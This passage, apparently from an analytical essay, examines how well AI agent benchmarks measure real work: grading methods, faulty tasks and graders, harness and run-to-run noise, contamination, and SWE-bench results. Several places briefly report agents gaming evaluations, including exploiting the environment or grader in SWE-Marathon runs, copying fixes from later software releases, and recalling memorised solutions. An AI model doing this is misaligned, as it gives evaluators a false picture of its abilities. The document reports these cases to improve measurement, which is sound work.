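Like the model of steps, the two formulas assume independence, and real tasks violate that assumption in the same way. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average would be 50%, and the formula would give a 0.4% chance of eight successes out of eight. The true share would be about 33%, almost all of it from tasks that GPT-5 never fails.

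A manager would much rather have an agent that fails predictably than one that fails at random, because the manager can learn which tasks to give the predictable one. A single average score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found that agents' 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if they must succeed in four runs out of four. The horizon would be four times shorter if all failures were independent accidents at a constant rate, and no shorter if each task always had the same outcome, so agents fall between these two cases.

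Repeating a one-shot test can also show that a model is unreliable. Kelly and colleagues (2026) wrote the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text.

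Because the questions target known weaknesses, the exam probably overstates how often models get easy questions wrong in general. But it shows that a model can score 97% and still be quite inconsistent, even when all the tasks are short. It also shows that test makers can measure consistency by repeating questions, without building a workspace.

### Harder questions instead of longer tasks

One-shot questions can test some of the compounding of errors and some of the repair. A hard mathematics question can require a long chain of reasoning in which one slip ruins the answer, and a model that reasons first has a chance to notice the slip and go back. If a long task is just a hard one, test makers could keep the one-shot format and write harder questions. METR gives this idea some support by describing the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, not of the time an AI spends on it.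 GPT-5's running totals also give it some support, since they include a single reply that involved more than 2,000 steps.

Difficulty and length don't always go together, so a harder question doesn't correspond to any particular length of task. Qwen3-32B failed at a long series of steps that it could do almost perfectly one at a time, and testing it on harder individual sums would not have predicted when it would fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

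Long tasks also make small differences in reliability easier to measure. Under the simple model, an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 37% of 100-step tasks and one with 99.9% accuracy completes 90%, so a few dozen tasks are enough to tell them apart. On an exam with 1,000 one-step questions, the first would make about ten mistakes and the second about one. An answer key with errors on 1% of the questions could easily hide this difference. Making the questions harder doesn't solve the problem, because the added mistakes have a different cause from the rare slips that ruin long tasks.

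Some long tasks can't be turned into questions. METR's typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can write those problems into a prompt in advance, because they depend on the fixes the agent chooses. By contrast, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

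## Grading finished work, and where workspace scores mislead

An agent can find the right files, edit them safely and finish a long task, yet still produce a report that nobody can use. The argument's fourth premise is that professional work must be acceptable to someone, while one-shot checkers mostly look for a right answer. Testing acceptability means grading finished work, which is harder than marking an exam, and this difficulty causes many of the faults in workspace benchmarks.

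### Five ways to grade a forecast

Xu and colleagues note that programs, people and language models can all grade work. The table shows the five main grading methods applied to the revenue forecast.

| Method | How it would grade the forecast | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A program looks for $582,180 in the report | A report that gives both $582,180 and the old figure passes |
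| Automated tests | A program runs the report script with several cancellation rates and checks the totals | The tests miss any fault that they don't trigger |
| Final state | A program compares the workbook with its starting version | An acceptable workbook fails because nobody foresaw its layout |
| Rubric | A person or model checks a list of criteria, such as whether the report explains the new rate | The list leaves out something important, or the judge misreads the report |
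| Blind comparison | An expert picks the better of two reports, one by the agent and one by an analyst, without knowing which is which | The expert prefers the agent's report, but neither is usable |

Benchmarks often combine these methods. Anthropic notes that one task can have several graders, each with several checks.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on common mistakes in grading and task design. For example, a program that searches a reply for the right answer should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. A check of the final state has to accept every state a successful agent could reach and confirm that nothing else has changed.

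Blind comparison needs no list of criteria, so it suits work whose quality is easier for experts to recognise than to define. But the result depends on which deliverable the work is compared with.

### Partial credit and acceptance

A rubric score usually gives partial credit, because it is the share of criteria that the work meets. Acceptance is a yes-or-no judgment about the whole deliverable. Suppose that a report has 19 criteria, all of them essential, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time. If the criteria are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is

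0.95^19 ≈ 0.38

The same agent therefore has a rubric score of 95% and a completion rate of 38%.

If the criteria aren't independent, the same rubric average can be consistent with a completion rate anywhere from 5% to 95%. The agent misses 0.95 criteria per report on average. If it never misses more than one per report, 95% of its reports have a fault and only 5% are complete. If it always misses either all the criteria or none, 95% of its reports are complete.

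Real results also show large gaps between scores and completed work. The best system on Workspace-Bench met 61.0% of the criteria but completed only 16 of 100 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's own tasks, although no model reliably met the required standard.

The threshold for success can also decide which agent leads. Here are three invented agents that each write many reports with 19 criteria:

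| How the agent fails | Average rubric score | Reports meeting at least 18 criteria | Reports meeting all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses exactly one criterion in every report | 94.7% | 100% | 0% |
| It misses each criterion 5% of the time, independently | 95.0% | 75% | 38% |
| It meets all 19 criteria in 70% of reports and only 10 in the others | 85.8% | 70% | 70% |

A different agent comes first in each column. The agent that always misses one criterion is very useful if it only leaves out the date, which someone can add in seconds, but useless if it always gets the total wrong. A single threshold can't reflect this difference unless the rubric separates essential criteria from minor ones.

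Acceptance is closer to what an employer needs, but more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a judge gets 94% of its verdicts right, roughly the rate at which experts agreed with the grading in PharmaCo, and its errors are independent. A flawless report with 19 criteria would then have an average rubric score of 94%, but the judge would find every criterion met only 31% of the time. A benchmark with a strict threshold and an unreliable judge can therefore give good agents low scores. Publishing both scores helps, since a large gap between them is a reason to check the individual verdicts.

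### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the agent has done the task. They applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

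One of the simplest faults was in the airline part of τ-bench. In 38% of its tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to check the rules and refuse. But the grader only checked that the database had not changed, so an agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

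Other faults made agents look worse or better than they were. In the part of OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser, 13 of the 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not the inputs' shape or layout in memory, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.

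When agents have similar scores, a small share of grading errors can change their rankings substantially. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified that found agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair. Because of such errors, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

These results date from 2025, but newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders by running them on work whose correct grade was known:

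| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a confirmed fault | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | The grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | The tests give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 | The model judge changes its verdict on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 | The tests accept a corrupted output |

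The MCP-Atlas judge also rejected a correct answer in 47 tasks because it was worded differently. A weak test produces a wrong score only when an agent submits work with the fault that the test misses, and the auditors constructed such work on purpose, so these figures don't mean that a third of all DeepSWE scores are wrong. The auditors also had a reason to look for faults in existing graders, because *Veritas* presents a system for generating better ones.

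Errors in both directions can cancel out in one agent's score but still hide differences between agents. Suppose that a grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 10% of incorrect work. An agent that really succeeds 60% of the time gets

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 74%. The first score is only two points off, but a difference of 20 points between the agents has shrunk to 16.

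SWE-Bench Pro's makers designed it as a longer and more realistic successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI encouraged other developers to adopt it, then audited its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. Investigator agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 to be broken, while experienced engineers, five for each flagged task, judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

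The broken tasks had four main faults. Some tests required details that the request did not mention. Some requests left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others suggested the wrong behaviour. In the remaining cases, the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It may pass them because the tests are weak, its code happens to match an unstated detail, or the published fix was in its training data. Scores at this level are therefore poor evidence of further improvement.

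An agent with tools may also find a published solution or material meant only for grading, in which case its score no longer measures how well it can do the work.

Independent reviewers have started to check benchmarks more systematically. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced its Benchmark Reviews, which are meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, Epoch reported that it had rated one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and that it lacked enough information to reach a verdict on another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The sample is too small to estimate how common flaws are, but it shows that outsiders often can't judge a benchmark from what its makers publish.

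*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) found the same problem in well-known papers. Eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully they explain their evaluation, while four older one-shot benchmark papers averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored all the papers alone in a single pass, so the exact figures are uncertain.

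### One score for a model and its harness

Model rankings on a leaderboard may partly reflect the harnesses the models ran in. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Papers often treat a 2- to 4-point gain between models as meaningful, so a 9.5-point difference from the harness alone would be a serious problem.

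But much of the evidence for large harness effects comes from single runs, and an agent's results vary even when the settings stay the same. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), and repeated many of the runs with the same settings as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model altered 26%.

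None of the three harnesses was consistently better. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks and could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses.

Some combinations of model and harness were exceptions, and a harness that helps one model can hold another back. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on a larger set of tasks. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, which probably explains at least part of the difference. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks.

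The harness had a clearer effect on cost for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was less than 10%.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22 agent benchmarks, is less reassuring. It estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. In the nine benchmarks studied most closely, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models.

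Their formula shows why longer tests may not help. With n tasks and q harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

v_model / (v_model + v_task/n + v_harness/q + v_rest/(nq))

Here v_model is the variation from lasting differences between models, v_task comes from each model doing better on some tasks than on others, v_harness comes from models suiting different harnesses, and v_rest is the remaining noise. Adding tasks reduces v_task/n and v_rest/(nq) but does not change v_harness/q. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, only from 0.148 to 0.153.

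The two studies are compatible. Liu and Han compared mature coding products, mostly on software repairs. Hardy and colleagues used existing leaderboards, which cover many fields and combine general harnesses with ones made for a single benchmark. They also found that the harness's effect varied greatly. Models ranked in a similar order across harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific computing, but not on Online-Mind2Web. The uncertainty is wide in both cases. It would be wrong to assume either that the harness always matters or that it can be ignored outside software.

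An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of computing resources. The highest and lowest scores were 6 points apart. Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before, so the allowance was affecting how difficult the tasks were.

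How much these effects matter depends on what a company is deciding. If it is buying a finished product, it needs to know how that combination of model and harness performs, and Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that benchmarks can rank such combinations well. But many leaderboards are weak evidence that a model's advantage will carry over to a company's own harness.

### Few tasks, high costs and few occupations

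Even with a perfect grader, a small benchmark gives an imprecise score. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate is approximately

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

The true rate could plausibly be between 50.4% and 69.6%. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 1,000 tasks, because halving the margin requires four times as many tasks. The nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied most closely have between 33 and 307 tasks.

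This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If many of them use the same company's files, one confusing folder can cause several failures, and the real interval is wider. The calculation also accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for faults in the grader or the harness.

The top models on a leaderboard are often separated by less than the margin of error. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on APEX-Agents, plus or minus 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9. That two-point gap is too small to establish which model is better at the benchmark's banking, law and consulting tasks.

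Chance can change an agent's score from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Scores vary more on smaller task sets. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 in an identical rerun, which raised its score from 73% to 87%.

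Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more efficient than comparing separate scores, but still requires many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

More runs are expensive. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full set of nine benchmarks at over $47,000. They found that models can be ranked more cheaply across different kinds of agent work by running a few tasks from each benchmark instead of many from one. For the same number of tasks, this would raise the estimated reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. That is enough for a rough ranking of models, but a company that wants to know how well an agent handles its own accounts still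 needs many accounting tasks.

Setting up the computers also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Leaving out tasks for technical reasons can make scores from different developers hard to compare.

Existing agent benchmarks also cover few occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a language model to match prompts from 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. It counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and at least one task in 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

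The 90% figure makes coverage look worse than it is. Mercor chose the 29 benchmarks itself, limited the number in each job family, and excluded saturated tests and those consisting only of questions. Much of the uncovered time is also physical work, which no set of computer files could test. But office work has large gaps too. The benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but very few of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree.

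Kan and colleagues built GDPx around the sectors where they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars, so these gaps matter less to them. But because of the gaps, GDPx gives a court little evidence on whether an agent can do a clerk's work.

### What one-shot tests do better

One-shot tests avoid many of these problems, and their clearest advantage is that they can isolate a skill. If an agent gets the revenue forecast wrong, it may have picked the wrong workbook, miscalculated, damaged a formula or run out of time. The subscriber question tests only the calculation. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better at arithmetic learns more from 1,000 such questions than from 50 forecasts.

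One-shot benchmarks can also be far more precise for the same money. A score of 60% on MMLU's 15,908 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points, while the same score on HumanEval's 164 problems has a margin of 7.5 points. The precision comes from the number of questions rather than the one-shot format, but adding a question costs very little, while adding a workspace task may require a prepared folder, hours of computing and an expert grader. Researchers can also cheaply repeat questions to measure consistency, or reword them to see whether the model depends on a particular phrasing.

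One-shot questions usually have clear answers. Two graders with the same answer key will agree on whether a model chose the right letter, but the experts who graded GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some of their disagreement may be legitimate, because professionals have different preferences, but it still makes small differences between agents harder to detect.

One-shot tests contain flawed questions too, but Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a good way to find them. The method looks for unusual patterns in many models' answers to each question. For example, if models that do well on the rest of a test keep failing a question that weaker models pass, the answer key may be wrong. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed. The method needs answers from many models, which cost much more to collect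 for a workspace test than for a one-shot test.

The settings affect one-shot scores too. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI experiment in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the settings. The one-shot format removes the tools and most of the harness, but testers still choose the prompt's wording and how much randomness to allow in the model's replies.

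### What better benchmarks can and cannot fix

Benchmark makers can repair many of the faults described above by adding missing tests, isolating the grading material, and giving every agent the same computing resources. They can also submit work whose correct grade they already know. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends these control submissions and a trial in which people check the model judge. An empty submission would have exposed the fault in τ-bench before anyone published a score.

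Such repairs can make a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, they removed faults that had inflated scores by about 33 points. But checking a benchmark once is not enough. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that some tests in SWE-bench Verified still rejected correct solutions after human reviewers had vetted the benchmark.

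Regular maintenance is a better approach. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a process for Terminal-Bench in which agents collect evidence about each task, including earlier runs and user complaints. Other agents then look for defects and propose repairs, which the maintainers review. But each repair changes the test, so an agent's score on the new version isn't directly comparable with an older agent's score on the previous one. A direct comparison requires paying to run the older agent again.

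Runs marked as failures also need checking. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 such runs from five benchmarks and separates real agent failures from grading errors and broken tasks. This can help identify agents that deserved to pass, but finding those that passed wrongly requires checking the successes separately.

Realistic tasks create other problems that benchmark makers can only limit. A report can be good in many ways, so no answer key can cover every acceptable version. Long tasks take time to run. An agent always needs some harness, which researchers can keep constant or vary but cannot remove.

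Choosing between a live and a frozen workspace involves a similar trade-off. A live website changes like the ones people use at work, but those changes may make the task easier, harder or impossible, as happened in OSWorld. A frozen copy gives every agent the same test, but it gradually goes out of date, and nothing unexpected happens in it.

Tasks taken from real projects are also hard to grade fairly. OpenAI explains that the requests and tests in SWE-Bench Pro came from people working together, often after long discussions. Their tests were meant to check one particular change, not every valid solution. OpenAI therefore wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. Such tasks can be fairer, but if the request states every requirement the tests enforce, the agent no longer has to work out what its colleagues want.

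## The measured gap in software work

Software is easier to grade automatically than most professional work, because a program can run the finished code. Researchers have therefore built coding benchmarks of many sizes, from a single function to projects that would take an expert days. Agents often do badly on a larger benchmark when it first appears. This may be because the problems are harder, there are more files, the work takes longer, or the grading is stricter. A new benchmark usually changes several of these at once, so a lower score doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

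### From one function to a whole repository

HumanEval gives a model one function to complete. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives it a whole repository and a real issue, which is a report of something wrong or missing in the code, and asks for a patch. The benchmark's 2,294 tasks were selected from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase, in 12 popular Python projects. Each selected pull request had resolved a reported issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. The model gets the code as it was before the change, and its patch counts if the tests that failed now pass and the tests of existing behaviour still do.

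An average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files, but the human fix for an issue edits an average of only 33 lines across 1.7 files. Early scores were low. Claude 2, the best model in the original tests, resolved 1.96% of the issues. GPT-4-turbo resolved 1.3%, although a system built on GPT-4 had reached 90.2% on HumanEval.

Each of these models got one prompt and returned one patch, so the original experiment was a one-shot test, not a test of agents. A search program chose which repository files to include in the prompt by matching their words with those of the issue. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, in about 40% of cases it found every file that the human fix had changed, and in almost half it found none of them.

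Jimenez and colleagues then gave Claude 2 better material for the same issues:

| Code in the prompt | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Files chosen by the search program | 1.96% |
| The files that the human fix changed | 4.8% |
| Only the lines that the fix changed, with 15 lines on either side | 5.9% |

Giving Claude 2 the right files more than doubled its score, but it still failed 95% of the time, so finding the code was a real obstacle but not the main one. Some of the other failures were almost clerical. When Claude 2 worked from files found by search, the test program could apply only 43% of its patches to the code. An agent would see the error message when a patch failed to apply and could try to fix it.

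The experiment is now only of historical interest as a measure of ability, because today's agents search repositories themselves. But a later study of how models write tests that reproduce reported bugs had a similar result. *SWE-Tester* (2026) found in its retrieval experiments that editing the code was still a bigger bottleneck than locating it.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, which was soon the standard test of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

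Many tasks were still faulty. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that enforces a detail that isn't in the request. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

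The other reason is contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so given only a task's ID. Memorized details can help a model pass a faulty test. For example, one task's tests required a setting named edit_only, which the request didn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that setting.

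The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, but Claude Mythos 5 has since scored 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from developers' reports. A model with that score fails about 22 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. The score doesn't show how many of these it passed by remembering the published fix.

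Solutions can also leak while an agent is working. A repository normally stores its own history, so an agent can look up the human fix if the benchmark's copy includes later changes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its version of the benchmark deletes all history after the issue and blocks network access. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered SWE-Bench Pro for the same reason. On a newer test, Senior SWE-bench, agents copied fixes from later releases of the software. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* notes that five tasks no longer count towards the score as a result.

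### Larger changes across several files

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) was designed to be harder to saturate. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, many of which require substantial changes to several files and could take a professional hours or days. Part of the set is private. According to Scale AI, the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage AI developers from training on their code, and another 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups.

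Every model they tested at launch scored below 45%. By June 2026 several models had scores on both benchmarks, which R&D World's table allows us to compare:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 points |

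The last column does not isolate the effect of larger changes, because the repositories, problems and tests differ too. In a later audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the public Pro tasks to be broken, and those faults alone could explain much of the difference.

The difference has since shrunk. LLM Reference lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, citing the model's system card of November 2026. If OpenAI's estimate is right and the score refers to the public tasks, the model passes at least 23 of every 30 broken ones. Pro has reached the same condition as Verified in a little over a year. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, no longer includes either benchmark in its coding results. It lists the model's scores on two newer tests, 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

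So a change isn't beyond current agents just because it spans several files. But a high score on one multi-file benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the developers' results that Morph collects. On SWE-bench CLI, which also consists of multi-file changes to open-source projects, the same model has the top score with only 16.6%, according to Snorkel AI. Snorkel promotes its benchmarks as ones that the best models haven't solved, so the low score partly reflects how it chooses them. The number of files can't explain the 73-point difference between the two multi-file tests.

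### Long projects on the command line

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 20 projects that agents carry out by typing commands. Some start from an empty folder, while others involve adding features, repairing bugs or restructuring existing code. The projects average 104 files and more than 15,000 lines, and each would take an expert over 1,000 minutes on average, or about 17 hours. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 average less than one file and take an expert about three and a half hours.

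Nine combinations of model and harness attempted each project three times. To pass, an agent had to meet every requirement and keep every existing function working. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 16.7% each, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 15.0%.

The way the projects were selected limits what these numbers show. Feng and colleagues began with 958 university assignments and 50 real workflows, ran the coding agent Codex on them, and dropped most of those it handled well. They report that Codex already excelled at most homework and at many whole projects. The benchmark therefore shows that agents failed on some long projects in early 2026, but not how often they would fail on a typical one. With 20 projects, each success is also worth five points.

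The partial scores are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 met 50.7% of the requirements on average. In 38.3% of its runs it met less than 30% of them, so many attempts went wrong near the start rather than through a small slip late in the work. It kept 99.1% of the existing tests passing on average, but broke at least one in more than a fifth of its runs.

Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found agents repeating a failing command with superficial changes, or mistaking a fault in the computer's set-up for a fault in the code. Simple coding mistakes were rare. The agents also stopped early by human standards, with Claude Opus 4.6 working for about 18 minutes on average.

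Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it could see its test results and try again, reaching a 55.0% pass rate by the third round. The same tests provided the feedback and decided the grade, so the agent learned what it was graded on, which a real client might never spell out. But the projects were just as long as before, so their length can't explain most of the failures that feedback fixed.

The results stop at Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and newer agents would very probably do better. Vals AI retired the easier test, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, as saturated in June 2026, but tests of very long work were still difficult. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), also with 20 tasks, an attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of the runs, an agent tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work.

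### Living with earlier changes

Benchmarks like SWE-bench start every task from the developers' code, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier changes. In an experiment that *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites, an agent built on its own code through 98 milestones, and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on codebases that evolve over time and found that they still struggled to avoid breaking working code.

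Results like these leave the cause open, because later milestones may simply be harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates that difficulty from the effect of the agent's own earlier code. The study uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later change twice, once starting from the code that human developers had written by then and once starting from its own earlier work. The request, the agent and the hidden tests are the same both times.

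In one case, the agent's first change to the Python library unidiff split the input into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

Across five coding systems and two models, agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. The rate was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass.

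Agents' code might be harder to build on because it is badly organised or because it is wrong. Pan and colleagues could separate these explanations. Two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed some earlier test. When the inherited code passed every test and the next task was still to be done, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents then scored 2.7 points higher starting from agent code than from human code, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 6.1 higher. Over three changes, then, the disadvantage came from uncorrected errors, and there is no sign that working agent code was harder to build on.

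I expect an ordinary team to lose less than 14 points, because developers usually add a test with each change, and the next person can see it fail. In this experiment the tests stayed hidden, and nobody asked the agent to repair old faults. But the experiment could also understate the loss, because the changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the human version, and untidy code may take more than three rounds to become a burden.

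### Would the maintainers accept it?

Every score so far comes from automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, also care whether others can read it and whether it follows the project's conventions. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 issues, and the maintainers didn't know who or what had written each one.

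The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged into their code, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

Even on this generous scale, acceptance was 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. The maintainers could choose among three main reasons for rejecting one:

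- the patch didn't properly fix the problem;
- it broke other code;
- the code was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

When a patch is rejected because it doesn't fix the problem, the benchmark's tests were too weak, whereas rejecting a patch that works but is badly written means applying a stricter standard than passing the tests. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but many of those additional patches were then rejected for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality.

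METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and send a new version. The maintainers reviewed the work without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study is now over a year old. In an earlier, smaller comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks, where human patches averaged over 500 lines. Patches in the later study averaged about 17 lines, so even small changes can pass the tests and still be unacceptable.

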